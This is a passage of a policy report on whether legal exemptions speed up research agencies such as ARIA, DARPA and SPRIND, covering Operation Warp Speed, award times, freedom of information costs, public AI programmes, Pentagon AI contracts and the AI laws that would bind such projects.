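GAO now lists 12 of the 14 recommendations as implemented, which overstates how much changed. Four of them asked agencies to consider a consistent way of tracking agreements made in national emergencies. The board that oversees the database discussed the idea in February 2022 and saw no need for it. GAO closed the four recommendations because the board had considered the idea, but agencies still have no consistent way to track these agreements.

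The agencies fixed a different gap, and since June 2022 they have been able to record which consortium members do the work. However, GAO found in a 2025 study that the Defense Department did not always record this.

Both unfinished recommendations concern consortium managers such as ATI. The Defense Department told its officials in 2023 to check that these managers were not making decisions reserved for government. It has not yet told them how to supervise managers whose work comes close to those decisions, but in September 2025 it promised to do so in 2026. HHS said in March 2025 that it was still working on its own guidance.

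### The trials overlapped, but companies still ran them

A vaccine normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, phase 2 measures the immune response and common side effects in up to several hundred people, and phase 3 tests safety and effectiveness in hundreds or thousands. The covid-19 trials were far larger. Johnson & Johnson, for example, planned to enrol up to 60,000 people in phase 3.

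GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) compared the development of the six vaccines with HHS's standard stages, using questionnaires, company documents and interviews. It found that the companies generally followed traditional practice, but faster. All six collected early safety data from a small group before starting large trials. They saved time by starting phase 3 while earlier phases were still running. One company reviewed its data and prepared for phase 3 in three weeks, work that might normally have taken six months.

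The companies also took some shortcuts before the human trials. At least half began phase 1 before completing certain animal studies. They ran these studies alongside the human trials or relied on results from other vaccines made with the same technology. One company could draw on more than ten earlier toxicology studies. Another did not take the time to find the lowest effective dose, and accepted that people might receive more vaccine than they needed.

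GAO based some of its findings on what companies said and could not check all of them against documents. It also did not assess whether the companies had met the legal standards for authorisation, which was the FDA's job.

Independent boards of experts monitored the data from the large trials. Board members could see results hidden from the companies and could recommend stopping a trial if the vaccine appeared dangerous. Two companies paused trials over safety concerns even as the government was pressing for a vaccine as soon as possible. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after a volunteer developed neurological symptoms, and the FDA did not let the American trial resume until late October. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial for more than a week in October because of an unexplained illness.

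### The FDA kept the final decision

The FDA used emergency use authorisation, which allows a product onto the market before full approval. The legal test is fairly low, requiring a company to show that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. For covid-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for more, including "clear and compelling" evidence from phase 3 trials.

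The FDA also wanted companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. That made authorisation before the November election very unlikely. President Trump called the plan a "political move" and suggested he might block it, according to American Oversight's *Covid-19 Oversight News*. The FDA published the requirement on 6 October anyway.

The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, after its outside advisers had discussed the data in public. Both vaccines were about 95% effective in their trials. The agency accepted a median of two months' safety data instead of the six months it typically expects for full approval, because most side effects appear within six weeks.

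Some risks became clear only after mass vaccination began. By January 2021, health officials had recorded about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. The trials had excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines, and such rare events would be hard to measure even in much larger trials.

The FDA was less careful with blood plasma from recovered patients, which it authorised as a covid-19 treatment in August 2020 without good evidence from randomised trials. Its commissioner exaggerated the benefit at a press conference with Trump and apologised soon afterwards. Later trials found little or no benefit for most hospital patients. The FDA used the same emergency power for the plasma as for the vaccines, so how well the public was protected depended on the evidence the agency chose to demand as well as on its legal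 authority.

The FDA's authority over vaccine release still mattered. HHS had placed a $628 million order with Emergent BioSolutions to reserve manufacturing capacity, and in early 2021 workers at its Baltimore plant contaminated millions of Johnson & Johnson doses. House Democrats investigated the contamination and whether Emergent had used a relationship with a Trump official to win contracts, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The FDA had not yet cleared the plant to supply the public, and the contaminated batch was never used. No American regulator has similar power over the release of frontier AI models.

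### What a single emergency can show

Operation Warp Speed is good evidence that a government can relax purchasing rules while keeping a strong safety check, because different bodies handled purchasing and safety. The Army, which could sign an agreement in weeks, had no power to authorise a vaccine. The programme is much weaker evidence that relaxing the purchasing rules produced the vaccines.

Moderna's case most weakens the argument that exemptions from contracting rules sped up the vaccines. Moderna worked under ordinary contracts and received authorisation only a week after Pfizer, which had an other transaction agreement but paid for its own research. Two companies are too few to prove that the rules made no difference, and Moderna may have benefited from the urgency of the whole programme.

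It is also hard to tell how much the flexible agreements sped up the vaccine awards. Six of the vaccine agreements took a median of 54 days from the request for proposals to the award. GAO had earlier found medians of nearly ten months for 11 flexible Defense Department prototype agreements and about nine months for 129 ordinary weapons-related contracts. So before the pandemic, the flexible agreements in GAO's small sample were no faster than ordinary contracts. The emergency, the existing consortium and the willingness to leave terms unfinished probably explain much of why the vaccine agreements were faster.

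Other conditions would also be hard to repeat. Congress provided enough money to make vaccines that might never be used, and companies could build on years of work with similar technologies. The virus was spreading so widely that trials could quickly show whether vaccinated people were less likely to fall ill. A research agency that funds ordinary projects over several years rarely has any of these advantages.

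The programme had also borrowed much of its staff and expertise from the Defense Department, whose partnership with HHS ended in December 2021. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that HHS had assessed its staffing needs but had no strategy for meeting them without the defence specialists. HHS approved a hiring plan in June 2023.

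## Do the exemptions make agencies faster?

Agencies known for speed usually have several advantages, so it is hard to tell how much each one helps. They may be exempt from a law, their staff may be able to decide without waiting for a committee or a ministry, and steady funding may let them commit money for several years. In an emergency, everyone involved may also put other work aside. Supporters of exemptions tend to credit the exemption, but the available comparisons suggest that urgency and experienced staff with discretion matter more.

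### Award times

Advanced Technology International (ATI), the consortium manager in Operation Warp Speed, publishes the most popular comparison of other transaction agreements with ordinary contracts, a chart of the two timelines. Its business depends on the agreements. ATI (2019) put the average time in its consortia from requesting proposals to starting work at less than 90 days. *Other Transaction Authorities in Government Contracting*, from NSTXL, another consortium manager, gives an average of 120 days or less to award.

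MITRE's *Debunking OTA Hype* (2019) examined ATI's chart, which rests on the firm's own estimates. Both timelines in the chart contain the same steps, such as defining requirements, evaluating proposals and legal review, which an exempt agency still has to complete.

Independent figures are scarcer and less flattering to the agreements:

| Awards | Time from request for proposals | Who produced the figure |
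|---|---|---|
| 11 Defense Department prototype agreements, before the pandemic | Nearly 10 months (median) | GAO |
| 129 ordinary weapons-related contracts, before the pandemic | About 9 months (median) | GAO |
| Six covid-19 vaccine agreements | 54 days (median) | GAO |
| Competitive defence contracts, 2019 to 2022 | 31 days (average), or 322 for high-value contracts | An audit cited by the Congressional Research Service |
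| Projects in ATI's consortia | Under 90 days, to the start of work (average) | ATI |
| Projects in NSTXL's consortia | 120 days or less (average) | NSTXL |

The agreements look three times faster or three times slower than ordinary contracts, depending on which rows are compared. The consortium managers also start counting only when a request for proposals goes out, after their members have joined and accepted general terms.

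Officials choose which projects get an other transaction agreement, and their choices can bias a speed comparison with ordinary contracts either way. If they pick small prototypes and willing companies, the agreements will look fast, though an ordinary contract might have been quick too. If they reserve the agreements for unusual work with inexperienced suppliers, the two sides may have to negotiate every clause, and the agreements will look slow. A fair test would compare similar projects.

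*Unveiling the Distinctions* (Hall and Schnepf, 2023), a thesis by two members of the US Air Force, compared the structure and wording of six matched sets of Air Force agreements and contracts from 2010 to 2020, but not their award times. It found that the agreements used less standard language but had much the same core content. It also quoted a lieutenant colonel who had worked on a review of defence buying for Congress. He said people wanted the agreements for speed "without really fully understanding what they are for".

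The Defense Department's data are not enough to determine whether the agreements work. Officials told GAO that even a well-written agreement could not make up for a poorly planned purchase.

### What freedom of information costs DARPA

FOI law does not directly delay an award, because an agency can sign a contract while a request is pending. But requests take staff time, and the prospect of disclosure may make people cautious. ARIA is exempt from FOI law. DARPA is subject to the US statute, FOIA, and so is the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which Congress created in 2022 to fund ambitious medical research.

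DARPA attracts few freedom of information requests. From 2009 to 2019 the Defense Department received an average of 47 a year that referred to the agency, according to Campaign for Freedom of Information figures that a peer read to a Lords committee (debate on Parallel Parliament). Six British research councils averaged 48 each in 2017–18. The Home Office and the Ministry of Justice each received nearly 5,000 in 2019, and the peer suggested that dealing with such numbers had shaped ministers' idea of the burden.

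A Conservative MP who supported ARIA's exemption said that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which now combines the research councils, receives more than 300 freedom of information requests a year and has a team just to answer them (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate*, 2021). But UKRI is made up of nine organisations, so that is an average of about 35 requests each.

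The Department of War's *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* allows only a rough estimate of the cost, because it has no separate entry for DARPA and some of its cost figures look inconsistent. The department spent $66.7 million on 70,441 requests, or about $950 each. Its central offices, which serve the secretary and the joint chiefs, spent about $2,800 per request. At that rate, 47 requests would cost about $130,000 a year, or 0.003% of DARPA's budget. Even at the mapping agency's $18,700 per request, one of the highest rates in the department, they would cost under $1 million.

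A British minister dismissed the American comparison partly because US agencies can charge fees. In fiscal year 2025 the department collected about $58,000 in fees, less than 0.1% of what it spent on requests. The fees may still deter some people from making requests.

A better reason for caution is that the DARPA count ends in 2019. Requests rose by 25% at the US department in fiscal year 2025 and by 21% at British government departments in 2025. *Asking for more*, a blog post on the British figures, suggests that people using AI to write requests are probably one cause. ARIA is also a small body without the FOI staff of a large department. Yet 300 requests a year at $2,800 each would still cost less than half a percent of its planned budget for 2026/27.

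ARPA-H is a closer match for ARIA because it is almost as young. It promises to make every reasonable attempt to answer requests within FOIA's 20-day limit, and it can withhold trade secrets. Its FOIA page doesn't give the number or cost of requests. Both agencies are too new for a meaningful comparison of their research results.

The argument that scrutiny makes people cautious is harder to test. Philip Bond, a professor who gave evidence on the ARIA Bill, thought people would find it easier to take risks if they did not feel "under a microscope". Tabitha Goldstaub, another witness, said that Google's "moonshot factory", X, had begun in secret to protect staff from feeling like failures, but had found that openness built more trust and led to better breakthroughs. DARPA's deputy director called the oversight of his agency "important to its success". All three gave opinions, but only the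 deputy director was describing a public research agency that already worked under FOI law.

In July 2025 Lord Vallance, then science minister, told the Lords that the government still had "no plans" to bring ARIA under the FOI Act, according to Hansard. He cited the view of the founders of ARPA, as DARPA was first called, on why other countries had failed to copy it. The founders worked without an FOI law, which Congress passed in 1966. But the law already applied in 1969, when ARPA connected the first computers of the network that became the internet.

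### How SPRIND got faster before its Freedom Act

SPRIND offers a useful before-and-after comparison because it sped up while the old rules still applied. People send it project ideas, and it gives the promising ones a validation contract, which pays for a few months' work to test their potential. The 2024 evaluation, which the Bundesregierung later gave to parliament, measured each step:

| Step | 2020–2021 | 2022–2023 |
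|---|---|---|
| From submission to the decision board | 4.5 months | 2.2 months |
| From the board's decision to a validation contract | 4.25 months | 3.4 months |

Overall, the process became about 35% shorter. The SPRIND Freedom Act cannot explain the improvement, because the Bundestag did not pass it until December 2023. Steady funding cannot explain it either, because SPRIND still received its budget in yearly instalments.

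More money and experience are more likely causes. SPRIND's budget from its two main ministries rose from €41 million in 2020 to €169 million in 2023, while the number of submissions it reviewed stayed between 316 and 384 a year. Its staff grew every year, and employees said applicants had come to understand better what the agency wanted. The comparison also starts soon after the agency opened in December 2019, and new organisations are likely to be slow at first.

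Staff discretion probably helped too, although SPRIND's reviews involve several people. An analyst and an innovation manager each assess a proposal, all the analysts and managers discuss it, and then a board of innovation managers and the managing directors votes. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the choice. Delays tend to arise when SPRIND needs outside experts who do not know its procedures, and interviewees said it still lacked enough expertise in AI.

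SPRIND's competitions, which use pre-commercial procurement, were also quick under ordinary law. Teams have six to eight weeks to apply, and the agency normally shortlists applicants within three weeks of the deadline. A jury of outside experts then hears the shortlisted teams, and the winners receive signed contracts within days.

Since the Act took effect, SPRIND has fallen behind on its reviews. It completed 78% of the reviews it had planned for 2024 but only 63.8% in 2025, against a target of 80%. Submissions rose from 447 to 686, so the likely cause is a shortage of reviewers. A legal exemption does little to fix that unless it helps the agency hire.

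### What research says about discretion

Researchers mostly explain the ARPA model by how its managers work. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) identified four main features: organisational flexibility, programmes designed from the bottom up, discretion in choosing projects, and active management of those projects. The first depends most on special legal powers, such as those over hiring.

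ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, is subject to FOIA and provides the best data. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2018) uses the agency's internal records to compare the projects that managers chose with those that reviewers' scores alone would have selected. The managers preferred proposals on which experts disagreed, especially if at least one expert was enthusiastic. Their discretion made the portfolio more uncertain and more creative.

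*Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups Funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger, Baker and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. They patented more than rejected applicants and other clean-energy start-ups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the other start-ups. The sample is small, and ARPA-E may simply have picked better companies. Neither study measured how quickly the agency made awards.

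Studies of ordinary government offices give clearer evidence on autonomy, because their work is easier to count. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with about 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Officers who received more authority over their purchases paid 9% less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where the official who had previously checked their purchases tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year.

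*Management, Organizational Performance, and Task Clarity* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2021) examined more than 3,600 tasks in 45 Ghanaian government organisations. Organisations that gave staff more discretion completed more of their tasks, mainly where it was clear afterwards whether a task was finished. This is a correlation, which may arise because well-run organisations are also more willing to trust their staff.

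These findings apply better to DARPA, which uses milestones, than to SPRIND, which judges breakthrough potential itself, or ARIA, which expects most projects to fail and needs another way to tell a well-chosen project that failed from a badly chosen one. The studies also concern permission to decide without a superior's approval, and none tested whether agencies work better when the public cannot see their records.

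### The best case for exemptions

Defenders can reply that agencies need skilled people to use discretion well, and that ordinary pay rules keep many of them away. This is probably the most persuasive argument for any of the exemptions, especially in fields such as AI where companies pay far more than governments. SPRIND's experience suggests that the problem is limited to some jobs. In a staff survey from spring 2024, a few months after the Freedom Act took effect, more than 40% of respondents had come to SPRIND from industry. About 85% of staff were on pay modelled on public-sector scales, while the other 15%, including the innovation managers, were paid outside those scales.

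The evidence that the exemptions attract new companies comes from what companies report. Firms that avoid defence work told GAO they were put off by slow awards and by the accounting and intellectual property rules that other transaction agreements can lift. Lifting those rules could save far more time than a shorter award process for a start-up that would otherwise have to build a special accounting system first. GAO's comparison of award times would leave out that saving, because it starts only when the government asks for proposals, and would also leave out companies that never bid.

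For equity stakes, the legal change clearly mattered. SPRIND once had to use subsidiaries for large projects, and setting one up could take six to nine months after the decision to go ahead. Staff had to draft the company's articles, apply to the ministry for a loan and commission an expert opinion on the terms. The evaluators blamed long approval procedures for much of the delay, and staff could not have avoided those procedures even with more discretion.

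SPRIND can now invest in companies directly. In 2024 it put €5 million into shares and €12.5 million into convertible loans, which can later become shares. In 2025 the figures were €13 million and €20.2 million, together about 8% of what the agency invested that year. These deals should be faster than creating a subsidiary, but SPRIND's performance indicators don't include how long a deal takes.

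## What frontier AI work do fast agencies and flexible contracts pay for?

Fast agencies spend a good deal on AI, but very little of that money goes to building frontier models. ARIA mostly funds safety research and tools for scientists, and DARPA works on making AI dependable enough for military use. SPRIND is the exception, as it runs a competition to found European labs that could rival the American and Chinese leaders. The US Defense Department uses its flexible agreements mainly to adapt models that companies built with their own money.

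| Programme | Public money | Legal instrument | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | ARIA funding agreements | Safety research |
| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | £49.8 million | ARIA grants, and a contract for a test site | Safety research, mainly on security |
| Scaling Inference Lab (ARIA) | £50 million | ARIA grant for the first £16 million | Infrastructure for running models |
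| AI Scientists (ARIA) | £6 million | ARIA funding agreements | Using AI in science |
| Next Frontier AI (SPRIND) | €125 million | Pre-commercial procurement | Building frontier models |
| Agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (US Defense Department) | Up to $200 million each | Other transaction agreements | Adapting companies' models |
| Genesis Mission (US Energy Department) | More than $320 million announced in December 2025 | Executive order, then awards | Using AI in science |

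### Safeguarded AI

ARIA launched this programme in 2024 to show that powerful AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Separate software, called a "gatekeeper", would let an AI system act only if a proof showed that it would stay within agreed safety limits. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

In this technique, called formal verification, people first write a mathematical model of a system, such as a power grid, and a specification of how it may behave. The specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. An AI system then searches for a proof that the design meets the specification. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so a small, trusted program can do it and nobody has to trust the AI.

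The guarantee depends on the model and the specification, so a valid proof will not protect people from a danger that both leave out. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current plan, that people will need to audit specifications and assumptions more carefully as AI takes over the proofs. The programme therefore also funds tools for these audits and research on who should decide which risks are acceptable.

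ARIA had planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a non-profit for the machine learning part of the work, according to its *Funded projects*. In late 2025 it cancelled the award and moved the money to the mathematical tools, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that specialised ones seemed less useful. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

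ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that rapid progress has disproved a hypothesis the original plan relied on, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Since May 2026 the programme has aimed to let large numbers of AI agents write software that comes with machine-checked proofs. It is starting with cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Its eight cybersecurity projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. DARPA had already shown that the approach could work on a small scale. Its HACMS programme, which ARIA's chief executive Kathleen Fisher once ran, produced verified software for a drone that professional hackers failed to take over.

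The new plan addresses the dangers of AI less directly. A gatekeeper would have restricted what powerful AI systems could do, whereas most of the current work uses AI to make other systems harder to attack. This could still reduce harm from AI-assisted hacking, but it would not show whether a frontier model was dangerous.

The change also shows how freely ARIA can act without ministers' approval. But ARIA published its reasons, along with the old and new plans, so outsiders can judge the decision.

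### Scaling Trust and the inference lab

Scaling Trust funds research on AI agents that act for different people and have no reason to trust each other. An agent negotiating a purchase, for example, needs a way to check who the other party is and whether it will honour the deal. A team at the University of Cambridge is trying to embed watermarks in a robot's movements. Two theory teams are using cryptography and complexity theory to study topics including models that produce a checkable proof with each answer.

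The centrepiece will be a physical arena in Britain where AI agents run organisations in a small economy. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes agents that will trade, operate machines and sell real products. Teams will compete for a multi-million-pound prize pool while others try to break their systems. ARIA publicly advertised the design-and-build contract, worth up to £10 million over up to three years, although procurement law did not require it to.

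The software is open source by default, so ARIA expects outsiders to be able to inspect and challenge it. This lets the public see start-ups' results that it could not get through freedom of information law, though not why ARIA chose one team over another.

The Scaling Inference Lab funds work on inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. CommonAI (2026), a membership organisation that develops shared AI infrastructure, received the first grant to build up British capability in inference. The work is not safety research, because cheaper inference would help anyone who deploys AI, including the companies that build frontier models.

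### DARPA's AI programmes

DARPA's recent programmes mostly concern AI that the armed forces can rely on. Its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year prize competition that ended in August 2025, asked teams to build systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 of the flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winners, Team Atlanta, received $4 million.

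Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams access to their models, so DARPA was paying for what the teams built around frontier models, while the companies covered the cost of the models.

Two research programmes are closer to safety testing. Artificial Intelligence Quantified, announced in 2024, looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will work and when it will fail. SABER, announced in 2025, is meant to create a team that attacks the AI in military systems as an enemy would. Both could produce methods useful to civilian testers. But they focus mainly on whether a system does its military job, and a model that does that job well can still be dangerous if misused.

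### AI for science

ARIA's AI Scientists projects test whether AI systems can plan experiments, run them in automated laboratories and learn from the results. According to ARIA's *AI in Science*, the call drew 245 applications, more than any other in the agency's history, and ARIA raised the funding from £3 million to £6 million. It chose 12 nine-month projects in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. Each team has one problem it expects its system to solve and another the system will probably struggle with, which should help show the systems' limits.

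Several teams work on biology, including cancer vaccines, new genetic regulatory systems and ways to deliver DNA into cells. The grants are small and no team is building a frontier model, but automated research in these fields could still cause harm outside the laboratory if someone misused it.

ARIA is also adding AI specialists to its activation partners. Open Athena (2026) announced in September that it would build and openly release scientific models, datasets and benchmarks. The arrangement was still subject to final contract negotiations, according to ARIA's *Activation Partners*.

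The American equivalent, the Genesis Mission, is much larger and belongs to an ordinary government department. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order required the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform where researchers could train scientific models and run AI agents. The department had to demonstrate a first version within 270 days, by August 2026.

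In December 2025 the department announced the first awards and signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such memorandums generally record an intention to cooperate and do not commit the government to buy anything. Genesis is meant to produce models for subjects such as energy and materials, while the companies continue to build general-purpose models.

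### SPRIND's competition to found frontier labs

SPRIND's Next Frontier AI Challenge is the only programme in the table whose main purpose is to create builders of frontier models. SPRIND (2026) announced the ten finalists on 17 July: three teams from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. It selected them after pitch days in late June, from applicants in more than 30 countries.

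| Stage | Ends | Teams | Maximum per team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | October 2027 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | July 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

A team that wins all three stages can receive €26.5 million, plus VAT. SPRIND takes no shares in return. It then wants to help each of the three winners raise about €1 billion from public and private investors.

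Each team had to propose an approach that could bring at least a tenfold improvement in some essential measure, such as energy use or the amount of data needed, rather than copy existing chatbots. SPRIND ruled out proposals that relied mainly on making models bigger. Some teams are working on AI for robots, others on systems that keep learning after training, and one is training a model on the internal settings of other neural networks.

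As in SPRIND's other challenges, the teams keep the rights to their results. If a team fails to commercialise its work, SPRIND can require it to license the results to others on fair terms, but only for three years after the agreement ends.

SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* names eight of the teams and lists the other two only as in "stealth mode". A month before the announcement, the German government had told parliament that all challenge teams could be found on SPRIND's website. Start-ups often hide their plans from competitors, but here the public cannot tell who is receiving up to €3 million of its money.

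### Does the SPRIND competition have safety conditions?

Safety plays little part in the published rules for choosing teams. The jury's four criteria are the approach, the plan for carrying it out, the team and the economic prospects. SPRIND's webinar slides, *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), also list what teams should achieve at each stage, including working prototypes, controls on spending and long-term access to computing power, but no safety tests. In the second stage, teams are expected to discover "technical secrets" that improve performance five to ten times.

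The slides are only a summary, and the binding conditions are in the call for submissions and the contracts with the teams. Safety is among the competition's wider aims. According to My Research Connect's *SPRIND Challenge*, a guide for applicants, SPRIND wants systems that are "controllable, auditable" and easier to align with European values. It also helps teams prepare investor documents on safety, governance and other subjects. This gives teams a commercial reason to think about safety, although investors may care more about whether the technology works.

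The jury could be a useful check because it decides at the end of each stage whether a team should continue, change direction or stop. Nine of its ten members are from outside SPRIND, and the other helped start the competition. Several have run or worked at AI companies, so they should be able to recognise a dangerous result. They would have to raise it on their own initiative, because the published criteria do not cover danger.

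The risk in the first stage is probably small, since €3 million is far too little to train a model that competes with the leading ones. The risk will grow if SPRIND's plan works, because each winner would then have about €1 billion and might no longer depend on the agency.

### How public money compares with private spending

Companies pay for almost all frontier AI development. Researchers at Stanford University estimated that corporate investment in AI exceeded $250 billion in 2024 and that companies produced nearly 90% of that year's notable models, up from 60% in 2023. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) uses both figures to explain why US agencies depend on companies for AI.

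SPRIND's budget for the competition is less than 0.1% of that year's investment, and the agency will spread it over two years. All the programmes in the first table together come to less than 1%, even with the Pentagon agreements counted at their full ceilings. The comparison is rough because the Stanford figure covers every kind of AI and includes company takeovers. The public figures also leave out some support, such as government supercomputers that AI developers can use.

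European start-ups offer a closer comparison. In the months before SPRIND chose its teams, AMI Labs in Paris raised more than $1 billion, and in London, Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion and Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million. The smallest of these sums was more than four times SPRIND's total. Johannes Otterbach, who helped to start the competition, called its money "a launchpad".

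This limits how much a government could achieve by attaching safety conditions to its research money. Conditions on SPRIND's grants would apply to ten young teams, but not to the companies that build today's most capable models, which do not need the money.

### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

Leading AI companies receive public money mainly when governments are their customers. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to speed up its use of advanced AI. GAO confirms that these were other transaction agreements, each worth up to $200 million. Actual spending can be far lower. OpenAI's agreement began with a commitment of about $2 million.

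The department announced the companies, the maximum value of each agreement and the general aim, which was to develop prototypes for combat and office work. It did not publish the agreements, so the public could not see the terms on testing, data or permitted uses. Each agreement was capped at $200 million, below the $500 million level at which the department must notify Congress in advance, although together they could reach $800 million.

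Civilian agencies bought AI more cheaply. In August 2025, the General Services Administration made deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under a government-wide purchasing scheme. The companies offered their chatbots for $1 or less per agency for the first year, so they were probably subsidising the government to win customers.

Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that a defence official confirmed the department had removed public records of about $200 million in ordinary contracts for AI surveillance. Project Maven uses AI to pick out possible targets in images from drones and satellites. The official cited exceptions in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, one of which covers national security.

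### The dispute over permitted uses

The terms on permitted uses became public only because Anthropic and the department disagreed about them. Anthropic barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

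On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for some of them. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a hostile country might exploit. The same day, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It published part of the agreement's wording and amended it within days, after critics said the limits on domestic surveillance were too weak.

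Anthropic went to court in March, and two courts ruled differently because the government had used two separate legal powers. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies that spring but remained shut out of defence contracts. Both rulings were provisional, so neither settled whether the designations were lawful.

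The department argued that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not kept up with what AI could do with personal data. Whichever side was right, restrictions that many people would consider public policy depended on a private negotiation. The flexible agreements did not cause the dispute, which could have happened under an ordinary contract, but they made it easier for both sides to negotiate the terms out of public view.

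### What GAO found about buying AI

GAO's April 2026 study examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department. GAO reviewed 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. The 2025 agreements with the four AI companies came too late for the detailed review. GAO chose the cases for their variety, so the results do not represent federal purchasing as a whole.

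It found a trade-off between speed and control. Officials complained that ordinary contracts were too slow for AI, and some at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that an award could take two years. But the faster routes sometimes left agencies unable to make demands of their suppliers:

| Purchase | What happened |
|---|---|
| Project Maven | The Defense Department wanted the technology quickly and at first did not define its requirements, so officials could not hold companies to weekly deadlines |
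| A tool to help communities plan for disasters | Officials used an existing contract to meet their deadlines, and could not require the company to test the tool after the award |
| A system to detect suicide risk in veterans' survey answers | The department dropped it in January 2023 because it was not worth the extra cost, and recorded no lessons for its similar projects |
| Targeting software for an Army combat vehicle | The Army rejected a proposed licence fee of about $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million for the fleet |

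The disaster planning tool came through a standard government catalogue, not an other transaction agreement. So even under the ordinary rules, an agency can lose the power to demand tests if it buys in a hurry on terms somebody else wrote. The Maven officials later corrected their mistake by adding performance measures to new contracts and trying out several companies on small awards first.

Testing was a problem at every agency GAO interviewed. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said no well-defined, universal tests for AI existed yet. Many agencies also lacked data scientists who could judge a company's proposal or check its product. Since April 2025, White House guidance has told agencies to test AI before they buy it, monitor it afterwards, and use data the supplier cannot see in independent evaluations. The tests are mainly meant to establish whether a product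 works for the agency, though the guidance asks for more documentation where an AI system could affect people's rights or safety.

GAO repeated its earlier warning that other transaction agreements can reduce accountability and transparency, but its four recommendations were more modest. It asked each agency to require officials to record what they learn from buying AI and share it through a common government library, because none of the four already did. All four agencies agreed with the recommendations.

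## Which AI safety rules would still bind an exempt agency's project?

Most AI safety duties fall on the company that trains or releases a model, so they apply whether the funding comes from investors or an exempt agency. ARIA's exemptions cover procurement and freedom of information law, SPRIND's cover supervision, budgets and pay, and DARPA's other transaction agreements avoid federal purchasing rules. None of these arrangements exempts a project from AI laws. The larger gaps are in the AI laws themselves, many of which leave out small developers, unreleased models and defence work.

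| Rule | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | The developer that releases the model in the EU | Work before release, purely scientific models, military and national security systems |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer | Models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million |
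| White House guidance on agencies' own AI | Federal agencies, including DARPA | Most research, and national security systems |
| 2026 executive order on frontier models | Federal officials | Developers who choose not to take part, and dangers other than hacking |
| Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute | Nobody | Any developer that declines |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, and the general-purpose models that companies build such systems on. The duties on models have applied since August 2025. They fall on a model's "provider", wherever it is based. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

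A public authority can be a provider too, so an agency that released its own model would have to follow the same rules. SPRIND is unlikely to release one through its frontier AI competition, because the teams would release any models themselves.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but none of these duties requires a safety test. Free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

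The Act requires providers to test models with "systemic risk", including by trying to make them misbehave. It presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, or individual calculations. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

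The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

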